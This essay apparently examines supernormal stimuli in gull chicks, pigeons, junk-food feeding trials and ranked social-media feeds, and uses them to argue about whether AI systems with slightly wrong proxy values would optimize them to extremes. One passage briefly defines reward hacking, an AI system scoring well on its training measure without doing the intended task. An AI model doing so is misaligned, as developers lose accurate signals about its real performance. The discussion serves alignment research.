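# Human superstimuli as evidence about whether intelligent agents push proxy values to extremes

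## Supernormal stimuli and the question they raise about AI

A supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, triggers an evolved response more strongly than the natural thing the response evolved for. The usual everyday example is a candy bar. The human taste for sugar, salt and fat evolved among hunter-gatherers, for whom foods rich in any of them were rare and worth some trouble to find. A candy bar contains all three in a concentration that no food of that time reached. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gave this description in a 2007 essay, and *Superstimuli*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, repeats it. Some later arguments about AI instead use the example of ice cream, which people now prefer to ancestral sources of fat such as bear fat.

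The taste for sugar is a proxy value. An agent wants a proxy value for its own sake, but the process that shaped the agent favoured the want because it tracked something else, called the proxy value's original function. The original function of the taste for sugar is nutrition. People can enjoy sweetness without knowing or caring about nutrition, so the enjoyment itself does not correct for food that is sweet but not nourishing. Under Goodhart's law, a measure of any kind similarly tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it.

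How far a proxy diverges from the value it stands for depends a good deal on optimization pressure, meaning how widely and how hard a process searches for options that score higher on some measure. A forager choosing between two fruit trees puts little optimization pressure on sweetness, while a company that tests hundreds of recipes on tasters puts a lot on it. An agent can also limit its search by satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A person picking lunch usually does something like this.

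AI developers also shape agents with measures that only approximate what they want. The resulting systems might hold proxy values that are close to the intended ones but slightly off. People who think about this disagree over whether such small errors would be a nuisance or a disaster. The pessimistic position rests on value fragility, the claim that extreme optimization for slightly wrong values produces a world nearly worthless by the right ones. Formal results on proxies give conditions under which something like this claim holds. Humans are the closest available example of intelligent agents that have both proxy values and the technology to satisfy them far beyond what was possible in ancestral environments. People describe this situation with the concept of supernormal stimuli, which comes from experiments on birds whose behavior is less simple than the textbook version suggests.

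### Gull chicks and model beaks

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at the red spot near the tip of its parent's yellow bill, and the parent then regurgitates food. To find out which features of the beak set off the pecking, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues showed newly hatched chicks model gull heads, each slightly altered, and compared how much the chicks pecked at them. According to *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009), Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that some altered heads, such as one with a long narrow bill, drew more pecking than a normal head. The most effective object was a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, and it did not look like a gull.

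Tinbergen's later accounts of his work don't match his original data. When he moved from Leiden to Oxford, he left data sheets and models behind, and decades later they reached Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden. Machteld (2013), who did a doctorate under ten Cate, describes this in a blog post that reproduces the abstract of ten Cate's essay on the discrepancies. In the early experiment recorded on the sheets, chicks saw yellow beaks with patches of various colours in various positions, and they pecked more at a black patch than at the natural red one. Tinbergen later attributed this to a mistake in his method, since he had presented the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the data. In subsequent publications he described an experiment with equal presentations that he had never carried out. Ten Cate's essay links this change partly to "expectancy biases", the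 influence of the result a researcher expects.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran both experiments with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had actually done, red did not come first. When they showed every model equally often, the ranking of the others stayed as it was and red moved to the top. So Tinbergen's correction was roughly right, although he had no experiment to base it on.

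Red did badly in the uneven design because the chicks saw the red model more often and lost interest in it disproportionately. This is habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It differs from satiation, in which each additional amount of something is worth less as one gets more of it. The chicks could hardly have been sated, since the cardboard models gave them no food.

None of this concerns the red rod, for which Tinbergen and Perdeck had offered no statistical test. Ross-Smith provided one in the related lesser black-backed gull, on Flat Holm in the Bristol Channel. In one experiment, 31 incubator-hatched chicks, on average less than a day old, each saw the rod and two flat card models, and Ross-Smith counted pecks over 30 seconds. The rod drew 21.7 pecks on average, against 17.1 for an adult head in profile. In a second experiment, with 22 chicks, the rod drew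 20.9 and the head 10.4. In a third, with another 22, the rod drew 22.0 and the head 20.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

So the rod's advantage ranged from a doubling to almost nothing. Ross-Smith attributes the third result to a ceiling on pecking rate, because most of the models in that experiment combined three of the rod's four features (length, thinness, red colour, white stripes), and a chick that sees enough of these features pecks about as fast as it ever will. That may account for the combined models, but it doesn't obviously explain why the ordinary head, which had none of the rod's features, drew about twice as many pecks as it had in the second experiment. The size of a supernormal effect apparently depends on circumstances that nobody has identified.

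The second experiment also tested the features separately by adding them to the ordinary head one at a time. White stripes raised pecking most, to 17.1, and red came next at 13.9, while extra length and extra thinness made almost no difference. The four separate gains added up to 10.95 pecks, very close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5. This suggests that a chick responds to a few cues independently and adds up their effects, rather than comparing what it sees with a picture of a parent. An object can then have all the cues without any resemblance to a parent that a human would recognise.

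Ross-Smith also varied the rod's thickness from 1 to 12 millimetres, with 54 chicks. Pecking was highest at intermediate thicknesses, rising from 13.3 at 1 millimetre to 18.6 at both 3 and 4.5, then falling to 15.7 at 12.

It is still unclear why chicks prefer the rod to a beak. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest sees its parent's bill from underneath, where the red spot looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of a head seen from below, and it did no better than the profile (16.2 pecks against 17.1). The rod may instead resemble food. Young chicks eat worms and small fish, some of which are long, reddish and ringed, and earlier researchers had noticed that chicks make peeping calls at model heads but peck at rods in near silence, as if at something edible. Ross-Smith found some support for the food hypothesis but could not rule out that the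 preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system. If the food hypothesis is correct, the most famous supernormal stimulus works partly by resembling food and only partly by exaggerating a beak.

### Oversized eggs

The egg experiments are closer to the popular idea that animals prefer a bigger version of the real thing. In the 1950s and 1960s, Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, replaced real eggs with about two hundred fake ones in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. *Baerends' eggs*, a University of Groningen article about its museum's collection, reports that the gulls cared little about colour or speckles. They ignored a flat egg beside the nest and had little interest in square ones, but would go to great lengths to get back a large egg with rounded edges. The article is written for a general audience and gives no counts, but Ross-Smith lists published studies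 that found supernormal responses to the size or colour of eggs in herring gulls, oystercatchers, greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

Baerends's gulls preferred giant eggs, larger than any they had laid, but his tests with flat and square eggs found that their shape preferences stayed close to normal. Animals therefore prefer exaggerated versions only along some dimensions.

### How a response can be strongest outside the range that shaped it

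There are two good explanations of how this happens, and they apply to different situations. The better understood one comes from the psychology of learning. If an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to one stimulus but not to a very similar one, the animal afterwards often responds most strongly to a new stimulus slightly beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension* (Livesey and McLaren, 2009) summarizes the original demonstration, which H. M. Hanson published in 1957. Pigeons learned that 550-nanometre light brought a reward and 560-nanometre light did not. When tested, they strongly preferred 540 to 550, but their responding dropped sharply at 530 and below.

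Kenneth Spence had given a theoretical reason to expect this in 1937. Reward at 550 creates a tendency to respond that is strongest at 550 and spreads to similar colours. The missing reward at 560 creates a tendency to hold back that is strongest at 560 and spreads in the same way. What the bird does reflects the difference between the two. With invented numbers, let both tendencies be bell curves with a standard deviation of 15 nanometres, and let the inhibitory one be 0.8 times as high:

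| Wavelength (nm) | Tendency to respond | Tendency to hold back | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The net response is higher at 540 than at 550 even though no pigeon ever received a reward at 540. Moving from 550 to 540 costs the bird a little of the pull and frees it from a lot of the inhibition. Further out there is hardly any inhibition left to escape, the pull keeps fading, and the response comes down again. (Hanson's birds dropped off more steeply at 530 than these made-up curves do.)

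The gull chicks had no training, so applying this to them means letting natural selection stand in for the reward. Chicks whose nervous systems responded to parents' bills and ignored the rest of the nest did better. If the things worth ignoring were mostly less red and less sharply marked than a bill, the strongest response could be to something redder and more sharply marked than a real bill. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed research on how animals from insects to mammals respond to unfamiliar stimuli, and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. They also found that response patterns look much the same whether the response is learned or inherited.

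The other explanation, which needs no contrast with a negative example, is that natural selection can act only on responses to stimuli that animals actually encounter. One gull might prefer eggs of normal size and reject anything larger, while another prefers the larger of any two eggs. In a colony where every egg falls within a narrow size range, both birds retrieve about the same eggs and raise about the same number of chicks, so selection favors neither preference. The difference shows up only when a biologist introduces a giant egg. Ross-Smith describes such preferences as hidden until an animal meets the right stimulus, and gives an example from frogs. Females of the species *Physalaemus coloradorum* prefer mating calls with an extra suffix, which males of their species do not produce. Males of a related species do produce it, and the preference is probably older than the call.

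This second explanation shows how an extreme preference can survive, but not why we should expect one. Where selection did not act on a preference, an animal could just as well be indifferent, as Baerends's gulls were to flat eggs. Something else has to explain why the preference favors extremes. For instance, "the bigger the better" may be easier for a nervous system to implement than a preference with an upper limit.

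Selection can act against a response to an exaggerated stimulus once that stimulus becomes common. A cuckoo chick in another bird's nest has a large, colourful gape and an intense begging call, and by most accounts (Ross-Smith notes a dissenting study) its hosts find it more stimulating than their own young. Once cuckoos exist, hosts encounter these exaggerated chicks regularly, and those that fall for them leave fewer descendants.

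### Responses that keep rising and responses that peak

Both explanations allow a response to go past the familiar range, but neither specifies how far. Ghirlanda and Enquist found two broad patterns. Along some dimensions, such as colour, a change redistributes a constant amount of stimulation across the sense organs, since a different wavelength shifts activity from some receptors to others. The response then peaks close to the familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the familiar response. Along other dimensions, a change increases or decreases the total stimulation. The response then often keeps rising, and animals respond considerably more strongly to some unfamiliar stimuli than to any familiar one. Endler and Basolo (1998), in *Sensory ecology, receiver biases and sexual selection*, call such preferences "open ended" and give a preference for larger and larger size as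 the example.

"Open-ended" is a risky description of a response, because every experiment has a largest stimulus and the response may start to fall just beyond it. In experiments on the brightness of light, some pigeons responded most to the most extreme brightness tested, but when experimenters tested six others over a wider range, all six showed a peak. A response that rises throughout the tested range is evidence about that range, and concluding that it rises without limit takes a further argument. Sugar concentration looks like a dimension of intensity, so one would expect liking to rise well past the sweetness of wild fruit, though not necessarily without limit.

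Livesey and McLaren report that in most experiments where people learn to tell apart two simple stimuli, such as two tones or two brightnesses, accuracy keeps improving toward the extremes and does not peak near the training examples. They suggest that people work out a rule ("the brighter one goes left") and apply it across the whole range, whereas pigeons respond to physical similarity. To test this, they made the rule hard to find. They taught 32 students to sort two nearly identical greens, one slightly yellower and one slightly bluer, and mixed in an unrelated sorting task so that the students could not easily compare the two colours directly. By the end of training, the students were right only about two thirds of the time. When tested on a wider range of hues, their accuracy at first peaked close to the training colours, as it does in pigeons, but they came to do best at the extremes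 as they saw more of the range. In a second experiment, they linked the early peak to participants who could not put the difference between the colours into words.

The experiment measured how accurately people sort colours, not how much they want anything, so it does not show that smarter agents go to extremes. A person can recognise that a cup of syrup is sweeter than a peach and still prefer the peach. But the result is relevant to one part of the problem, because an agent that represents its target as a relation ("more of this") can extend it to cases far from any it has met, which an agent that goes by resemblance to familiar cases cannot do.

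### Two yardsticks for going wrong

Writers often apply the gull findings directly to modern life. An essay in The Scientist lists sugary drinks, French fries and huge-eyed stuffed animals as supernormal stimuli that humans make for themselves. It counts them, along with television and video games, among the driving forces of today's problems, and it even includes the wars of the past century. The gull experiments help less the further down that list one goes. They compared an artificial object with a natural one by counting a single response in animals with almost no experience, and nobody has done anything comparable for wars.

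The move also leaves unclear what it means for a response to go wrong. The wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum defines superstimuli as detrimental to "survival, reproduction, or other high-level goals", which combines two standards. One is evolutionary fitness, roughly how many surviving descendants an individual leaves. The other is a person's considered preferences, meaning what they want on reflection rather than in the moment. A gull chick pecking at a knitting needle does badly by the standard of fitness, and it makes little sense to ask about its considered preferences. People's considered preferences, however, often differ from what would increase their fitness.

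- Sex with contraception satisfies a proxy value while removing its original function almost completely. By the standard of fitness this is about as clear a failure as there is, and most people who use contraception would call it a success.
- Someone who spends every evening on a phone and later wishes they hadn't has gone wrong by their own considered preferences. Their number of descendants may be exactly what it would have been.
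- A severe opioid addiction typically does badly by both standards.

People who agree on all the facts about a modern product may still disagree about whether it is harmful, because they judge it by different standards, such as reproductive fitness or people's considered preferences. The choice of standard also changes what the human case could teach about AI. Developers are roughly in evolution's position as the source of the agent's values, so judging by fitness corresponds to asking whether an AI system still does what its developers shaped it to do. Judging by considered preferences corresponds to asking whether the system gets what it would want on reflection. A system could get what it would want on reflection and still be useless to its developers, just as a couple can be happy without children even though their happiness is no evidence against the claim that human desires have drifted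 from reproduction.

### Three optimizers

The candy bar also has more than one process behind it. Evolution produced the taste for sugar. Firms searched for the recipe. A particular person then decides whether to buy one, and how many. Each of these can put optimization pressure on something, but they search different spaces and keep different scores. Each has a possible counterpart in AI:

| Optimizer | What it searches through | What counts as a high score | Possible counterpart in AI |
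|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Inherited variations in the agents themselves | Surviving descendants | Training, which adjusts a model until it does well on the developers' measure |
| The market | Products, recipes, designs | Sales, or time and attention | Parties exploiting a system, who search for inputs that trigger its learned responses |
| The individual | Options open to that person | The person's own wants | The system's own planning toward what it values |

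The market is an outside optimizer, a process that searches for whatever triggers someone else's proxy values. Natural selection played this role in the cuckoo lineage, but among people the clearest examples are commercial. Thinking Complete's 2018 blog post *The age of superstimuli* points to social media sites that test every small detail on users to keep them there longer, and to apps that hand out rewards on an unpredictable schedule, as slot machines do. The author thinks that self-control and, sometimes, regulation are the only restraints left, and expects better technology to weaken both. The post supports this account of an arms race between firms and their customers with familiar examples rather than data.

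Own search, by contrast, is when an individual looks for options that score high on their own values. The search can stop at a good enough option (satisficing) or continue relentlessly. In its most direct form it becomes wireheading, in which an agent stimulates its own reward system instead of obtaining what the system normally responds to. Outside optimization and own search are hard to tell apart in the human evidence because nearly every supernormal stimulus that people consume came from a firm that profits when they consume more. If a man eats a whole bag of chips, he does so partly because of the recipe and partly because of his own search. We would need a comparison that separates the two to learn how hard people push on their proxy values without outside optimization.

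The counterparts in the right-hand column are loose. Evolution adjusts a lineage over many generations and stops changing an individual at conception, while training adjusts a single model directly and developers can resume it later. Reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its training or test measure without doing the intended task, also does not fit neatly into one row. A system might do this because it values the score, or because training rewarded the trick and left a habit with no wider aim, and the two can look identical from the outside.

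### Two inferences from the same facts

People who worry about AI can read the history of the candy bar as a warning. Long and severe selection for fitness produced humans who want sweetness rather than fitness, and once they had the technology, they made foods that satisfy that want but serve its original function badly. An AI system trained on approximate measures of what its developers care about could acquire approximate values in the same way. If it searched much harder than people do for ways to satisfy those values, value fragility implies that very little of what its developers cared about would be left.

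Others point out that most people who could afford to live on candy do not. Their values are proxies, and they are intelligent enough to pursue them much further, but they get full, get bored, settle for what is good enough and care about other things as well. On this reading, intelligent agents with slightly wrong values do not generally tend to push any one of them to an extreme, so an AI system whose values are approximately right might be all right too.

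## Junk food and the limits of appetite

How much the limits on human wants should reassure us depends on where those limits lie, and researchers have measured them best for food. In several trials since 2019, they have offered people more food than they needed, told them to eat as much as they liked, and recorded how much they ate. Companies developed much of this food by searching for products that sell.

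### The bliss point

Firms limit how much sugar they add because people dislike a drink or sauce that is too sweet. Howard Moskowitz, a food scientist and market researcher who worked on Prego spaghetti sauce and Cherry Vanilla Dr Pepper, described the basic test to Retro Report, a producer of short documentaries. He gave tasters about eight sugar solutions of different strengths and asked them to rate how sweet each one seemed and how much they liked it. Liking rises with sweetness up to a middle level, which Moskowitz calls the bliss point, and then falls.

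Some animal responses kept rising with intensity across the whole range tested, but this peak lies within the range that a manufacturer can easily produce. A firm that wants people to like its drink therefore aims for the peak, and it loses customers if it overshoots.

Finding the most appealing recipe gets harder when several ingredients interact. An article reposted by the website Grandmother Africa describes how Cadbury Schweppes hired Moskowitz to develop a new Dr Pepper flavour by varying the amounts of cherry flavouring, vanilla flavouring and basic Dr Pepper syrup. His team prepared 61 slightly different formulas, 31 regular and 30 diet, and ran 3,904 tastings in several American cities, or 64 per formula. Testing every combination of five levels of each component would have taken 125 formulas for a single version, so the team tried only some of the possibilities. Food companies have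 little reason to publish such counts, so it is hard to know how typical 61 is.

Moskowitz did similar work on Prego, for which Campbell supplied the salt, sugar and fat. He wrote of the project that "more is not necessarily better." According to Grandmother Africa, half a cup of the traditional sauce contains more than two teaspoons of sugar and a third of the daily sodium recommended for most American adults.

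These tests measure how much people like a sample. Firms ultimately care about sales, and how much a person eats over a week could depend on things that a sip doesn't reveal. Nutrition researchers have concentrated on two of these, energy density (calories per gram) and eating rate, which depends a lot on whether the food is soft or needs chewing.

### Four weeks in a hospital ward

The best-known measurement comes from *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). Ten men and ten women lived on a research ward for 28 days. They ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for another two, in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's results on the two diets. The Nova classification system defines ultra-processed foods as industrial formulations of cheap ingredients and additives, such as sweets,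 breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread.

Participants got three meals a day, with up to an hour for each, and snacks were always available. The researchers matched the two diets, as served, for calories, sugar, fat, salt, fibre and overall energy density. They served about twice as much as each person needed to keep a stable weight, roughly 5,435 calories a day on either diet.

People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed diet. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, and protein intake did not change. Over two weeks on each diet, people gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed one and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

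For the question of extremes, total intake matters more than the difference between the diets. During the period when the researchers also measured energy expenditure, participants on the ultra-processed diet ate about 2,960 kcal a day, about 420 kcal more than they burned. But they left almost half of the available calories uneaten, even though the food was free, nobody had asked them to hold back, and they had little else to do all day.

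Individual responses varied widely around that average. Science News reported that nine of the participants ate many more calories on the ultra-processed diet, up to 1,500 kcal a day more, while a few people's weight change did not differ between the diets. Neither body size nor sex explained who reacted strongly, and Hall said his team didn't know what did.

The effect also did not appear on the one day a week that participants spent in a sealed chamber that measured their metabolism. The researchers served a separate menu on those days, and intake was almost the same on the two diets, at 2,651 and 2,627 kcal. Confinement might suppress extra eating, or the extra eating might depend on the particular meals. The second possibility would make it harder to draw conclusions about ultra-processed food as a class.

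### Does the extra eating last?

Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, argue that the effect in Hall's trial was probably temporary. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day. They calculate that if this had continued, the gap in intake between the diets would have approached zero within another two weeks.

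This is a fair worry but not a strong argument. Intake also fell slightly on the unprocessed diet, so the gap was closing more slowly than the 25 kcal figure implies, and the gap was still 459 kcal in the final week of each diet. A straight line fitted to fourteen days of data cannot show whether the decline would have continued or levelled off. Longer trials would give better evidence, but they have to let people go home, where researchers can no longer observe what they eat.

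*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers delivered food to the homes of 55 adults in England. All were overweight or obese and already got at least half of their calories from ultra-processed products. Each participant was to follow a minimally processed diet for eight weeks and an ultra-processed one for another eight, eating as much as they liked. Both diets met the Eatwell Guide, the British government's advice on healthy eating, which does not mention processing.

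Participants lost 2.06% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one, a difference of about one kilogram. They reported eating about 500 kcal a day less than before on the minimally processed diet and about 290 less on the ultra-processed one. Their control over cravings also improved more on the minimally processed diet.

The order of the diets affected the result, and the difference came mainly from the first eight weeks. The result is also complicated by twelve people dropping out, ten of them during the minimally processed diet, two in the break between diets, and none during the ultra-processed diet. Participants rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavour and for how easy it was to receive and prepare. Some people seem to have quit rather than keep eating the food on which participants lost more weight.

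Reviewers disagree about what these trials show together. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, a 2026 review, interprets them as converging on higher intake and worse weight outcomes. Rutigliani and colleagues class five trials as food interventions. By their count, people on the ultra-processed diet gained weight in two of the five, stayed at the same weight in two and lost some weight in one. They conclude that the trials do not establish a causal link to obesity.

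Much of this disagreement comes from using different comparisons. Ultra-processed food had no consistent effect on weight relative to where people started, but people often ended up heavier on it than on a minimally processed diet, though not in every trial. Starting weight is a poor baseline in the British trial because the participants had an average body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of nearly 33 and were already getting two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. They had probably already gained most of whatever weight such a diet adds.

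### Which property of the food matters

Participants in Hall's study rated the meals on the two diets as about equally pleasant and reported similar hunger and fullness. These data do not support the hypothesis closest to the idea of a superstimulus, which is that people eat more ultra-processed food because it tastes better. If a supernormal taste did cause the extra 508 kcal, people did not notice that they liked the food more.

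Energy density is a better candidate. Hall's team matched the two diets on it only by dissolving fibre supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed diet, and drinks do little to fill people up. Without drinks, the ultra-processed diet had about 85% more calories per gram. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake* (Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the same data to see which foods people chose from their trays. HealthDay's *People on Unprocessed Diet Eat More Food But Fewer Calories* (2026) reports that people on the unprocessed diet filled up on fruit and vegetables, and that their meals weighed 57% more than those on the ultra-processed diet but contained fewer calories.

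Eating rate is the other main candidate. Hall's participants ate the ultra-processed meals about 17 kcal a minute faster, and those whose speed differed most between the diets also tended to differ most in intake (a moderate correlation of 0.45). *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* reports that in a smaller Japanese trial, nine men ate 813 kcal a day more on an ultra-processed diet. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle notes that the researchers attributed this to less chewing. The trial is very little evidence, though, because it was so small and each diet lasted only one week.

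A cleaner test holds processing fixed and varies texture. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for 14 days each, one of foods whose texture makes people eat slowly and the other of foods people eat quickly. They report that eating rate affected energy intake throughout the two weeks. Since both diets were ultra-processed, that category cannot explain the difference in intake.

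Hall then designed a second ward trial to separate energy density from what he calls hyperpalatable foods, meaning foods that combine a lot of fat with sugar, fat with salt, or carbohydrate with salt. He described interim results from the first half of the participants to Bonnie Liebman of the magazine Nutrition Action:

| Diet | Energy density | Hyperpalatable foods | Intake in the interim results |
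|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | Low | Few | Baseline for comparison |
| Ultra-processed | High | Many | About 1,000 kcal a day more |
| Ultra-processed | High | Few | More, though perhaps by a smaller amount |
| Ultra-processed | Low | Few | No overeating |

On the diet high in both properties, participants gained about two pounds in a week. The ultra-processed diet low in both still contained dyes, emulsifiers and preservatives, so Hall doubts that additives matter much for overeating. BiotechHunter's trial listing, *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism*, gives 66 participants and a completion date of August 2025. The full results could still change these findings, particularly on the separate contribution of hyperpalatable foods, which is unclear from the interim figures.

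*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* (2025), which appeared in print in 2026, reports a trial that fits the same pattern. Its 27 participants, aged 18 to 25, spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on a diet with no ultra-processed food. Unlike in Hall's trial, the researchers fixed the amount of food and matched the diets for energy density, then let participants eat freely from a buffet after each diet. Overall, people ate no more at the buffet after the ultra-processed diet. Those aged 18 to 21 did eat more, but this result came from an exploratory analysis of a small group and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

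Processing may still have effects that these properties don't account for. SciTechDaily's *Same Calories, Same Nutrients* reports on a Virginia Tech trial in which healthy adults released more insulin after a 300-kcal ultra-processed meal than after a minimally processed one with nearly identical nutrients. But the researchers set the meal sizes, so the result isn't direct evidence of how much people would choose to eat.

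### What stops people eating

Several mechanisms limit intake over different lengths of time. Within a meal, the stomach stretches and the gut releases hormones that reduce hunger. These signals take time to arrive, which is one reason people eat more when they eat fast. They also respond imperfectly to calories, since a large salad stretches the stomach more than a small piece of cheesecake does. Fullness is therefore a proxy too, though the weight and bulk of a meal were a fairly good guide to its energy when most foods had a modest energy density.

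Appetite is an imperfect guide, but people do not ignore calories altogether. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, another reanalysis of Hall's meals, argues that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals, contrary to the older view that they passively eat the same amount of food whatever it contains. That would help explain why an 85% increase in the energy density of the solid food produced a much smaller increase in intake.

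Sensory-specific satiety is a second limit on appetite within a meal. As someone eats a food, their liking for it drops much more than their liking for foods with a different taste or texture, so a person who cannot finish their pasta may still have room for cake. This makes it hard for any one product to dominate a diet, however well its maker has tuned it. But a shop full of different products can partly get around the limit. Hall told Liebman that supermarkets offer an "illusion of diversity", because most of their products derive from corn, soy, wheat and rice. Varied flavours on top of the same few crops would keep renewing appetite without making the diet much more varied.

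The slowest mechanism acts on body weight over months and years. When people lose weight, their appetite grows and their bodies burn fewer calories, partly because a smaller body needs less energy. Hall studied contestants on *The Biggest Loser*, an American television show that paid $250,000 to whoever lost the largest share of their weight. They cut their calories by about 65%, exercised for three or more hours a day at first, and had lost 130 pounds on average by week 30. Six years later they had regained about two thirds of it, and their metabolic rates had not recovered.

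Weight gain also limits itself, mostly because a heavier body burns more energy, so a fixed increase in food intake eventually stops producing a surplus. Suppose each extra kilogram raises daily expenditure by 25 kcal. The 420 kcal daily surplus of Hall's participants would then disappear after a gain of about 17 kg. A person 1.70 metres tall who began at 78 kg (BMI 27) would stop at 95 kg (BMI about 33). A small, bounded daily error can therefore still make a moderately overweight person obese.

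### The average and the tail

Doctors define obesity as a BMI of 30 or more and severe obesity as 40 or more. Rutigliani and colleagues report that obesity in the United States rose from about 12% in 1980 to almost 35% in 2016. The US National Center for Health Statistics, which weighs and measures a sample of the population, found obesity in about 40% of adults in its 2021 to 2023 survey, up from about 30% around 2000. Severe obesity roughly doubled over the same period, from under 5% to nearly 10%.

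A moderate weight gain across a whole population produces this pattern, because the share of people above a high weight threshold grows faster, in relative terms, than the share above a lower one. People also differ a lot in how strongly they react to the same food, as Hall's ward trial showed over only two weeks. He told Liebman that genes account for 40 to 70% of the differences in body size between people who share an environment. Genes have not changed enough in fifty years to explain the rise in body size, but they may largely determine who gains the most when the food changes.

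Researchers also dispute whether ultra-processed food caused the rise. Rutigliani and colleagues point out that its share of the American diet stayed within a few percentage points of its 1988 level while obesity climbed. They also compared 97 countries and found that growth in sales explained at most 5.3% of the differences in obesity trends within any income group. Both comparisons are crude, and they warn that sales are a poor measure of what people eat. Still, the findings count against the claim that ultra-processed food alone caused the rise. Hall gives a broader explanation. He blames an agricultural policy that rewarded producing as many calories as possible, so that the four main American crops now yield 15,000 kcal per person per day. Most of that goes to animal feed, fuel or export, and the cheap remainder goes into processed food.

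Most American adults do not eat without limit, although food is cheap and available at all hours. About six in ten are not obese. But one in ten is severely obese, and for that group, their overeating is a serious medical problem even though it has limits.

### Turning the drive down

In the last few years many people have started using drugs to reduce their appetite instead of resisting it. GLP-1 is a gut hormone that signals fullness after a meal. Drugs such as semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, activate the same receptors for much longer than the natural hormone does. In the main trial, published in 2021, participants who took weekly semaglutide injections lost about 15% of their weight in 68 weeks, against 2 to 3% on a placebo. People on these drugs often report thinking about food less. When trial participants stopped the injections, they regained about two thirds of the lost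 weight within a year, much as the television contestants did over six years.

In 2025 Gallup polling, about 12% of American adults said they had taken an injectable drug of this type to lose weight, roughly double the share in early 2024. The obesity rate in the same polling, based on self-reported height and weight, was 37%, down from nearly 40% in 2022. The drugs are an obvious possible cause of the decline, but the timing alone does not prove they caused it.

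People who take appetite-suppressing drugs want food for its own sake, but how much they want it conflicts with their considered preferences about their health and appearance. They resolve the conflict by weakening the want, which is an unusual way to treat a proxy value and close to the opposite of wireheading. These drugs also show that firms do not always push appetite upwards. A drug company that searches for molecules to suppress hunger is an outside optimizer too, and it makes its money from what people want on reflection.

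### Firms and eaters as optimizers

There is good evidence that firms search hard for what people like, at least for products whose development became public. The evidence that this search causes overeating is weaker than it looks, because Moskowitz optimized liking, and Hall's participants liked both diets about equally but ate far more calories on the ultra-processed one. Energy density and softness may explain most of the difference, and firms might produce both for reasons unrelated to appetite. Ultra-processed food keeps well, saves time and is cheap. In Hall's trial, the ingredients for a week of ultra-processed meals at 2,000 kcal a day cost $106, against $151 for unprocessed meals. Those advantages matter a great deal to shoppers but not to trial participants who eat for free on a ward, so the trials may miss a large part of how firms increase consumption. Measuring the effect of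 a firm's tuning would require comparing the same product before and after it was tuned, and no trial has done this.

Hall's participants hardly optimized. They didn't eat the most calories available, and they don't seem to have eaten for maximum pleasure, since their intakes differed so much between equally pleasant diets. They ate until they felt full. Because fullness depends on the bulk of the food and how long eating takes, as well as on energy, people given dense, soft food ate some hundreds more calories a day before stopping, but they still stopped. People may also stop because they are content with good enough, but the ward trials' results can be explained without that.

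A ward is poor evidence about planning, since the participants could not shop, cook or choose a menu. Outside the ward, the clearest examples of people putting sustained effort into their eating are the *Biggest Loser* contestants and the millions who use weekly injections, and in both cases the effort went into wanting or eating less.

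## Pornography and engagement-ranked media

The effect of a firm's tuning is easier to isolate for social media than for food, because a platform can show one person posts from the same accounts with the tuning switched on or off. Contraception also provides some evidence about how hard people try to satisfy a strong drive when nobody is working on the stimulus, because it removed most of the risk of pregnancy from sex without any firm redesigning sex itself.

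### How a ranked feed learns

Early social media feeds mostly showed the latest posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. An engagement-ranked feed instead sorts posts by how likely the person is to react to them. The details vary by platform, but the process usually runs in a loop:

1. The platform collects candidate posts, from accounts the user follows and often from strangers.
2. A statistical model, which the company has trained on past behaviour, estimates how likely this user is to click on each post, reply to it, share it or keep watching.
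3. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest totals at the top.
4. The platform records what the user actually does, and the company trains the next version of the model on those records.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's model reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

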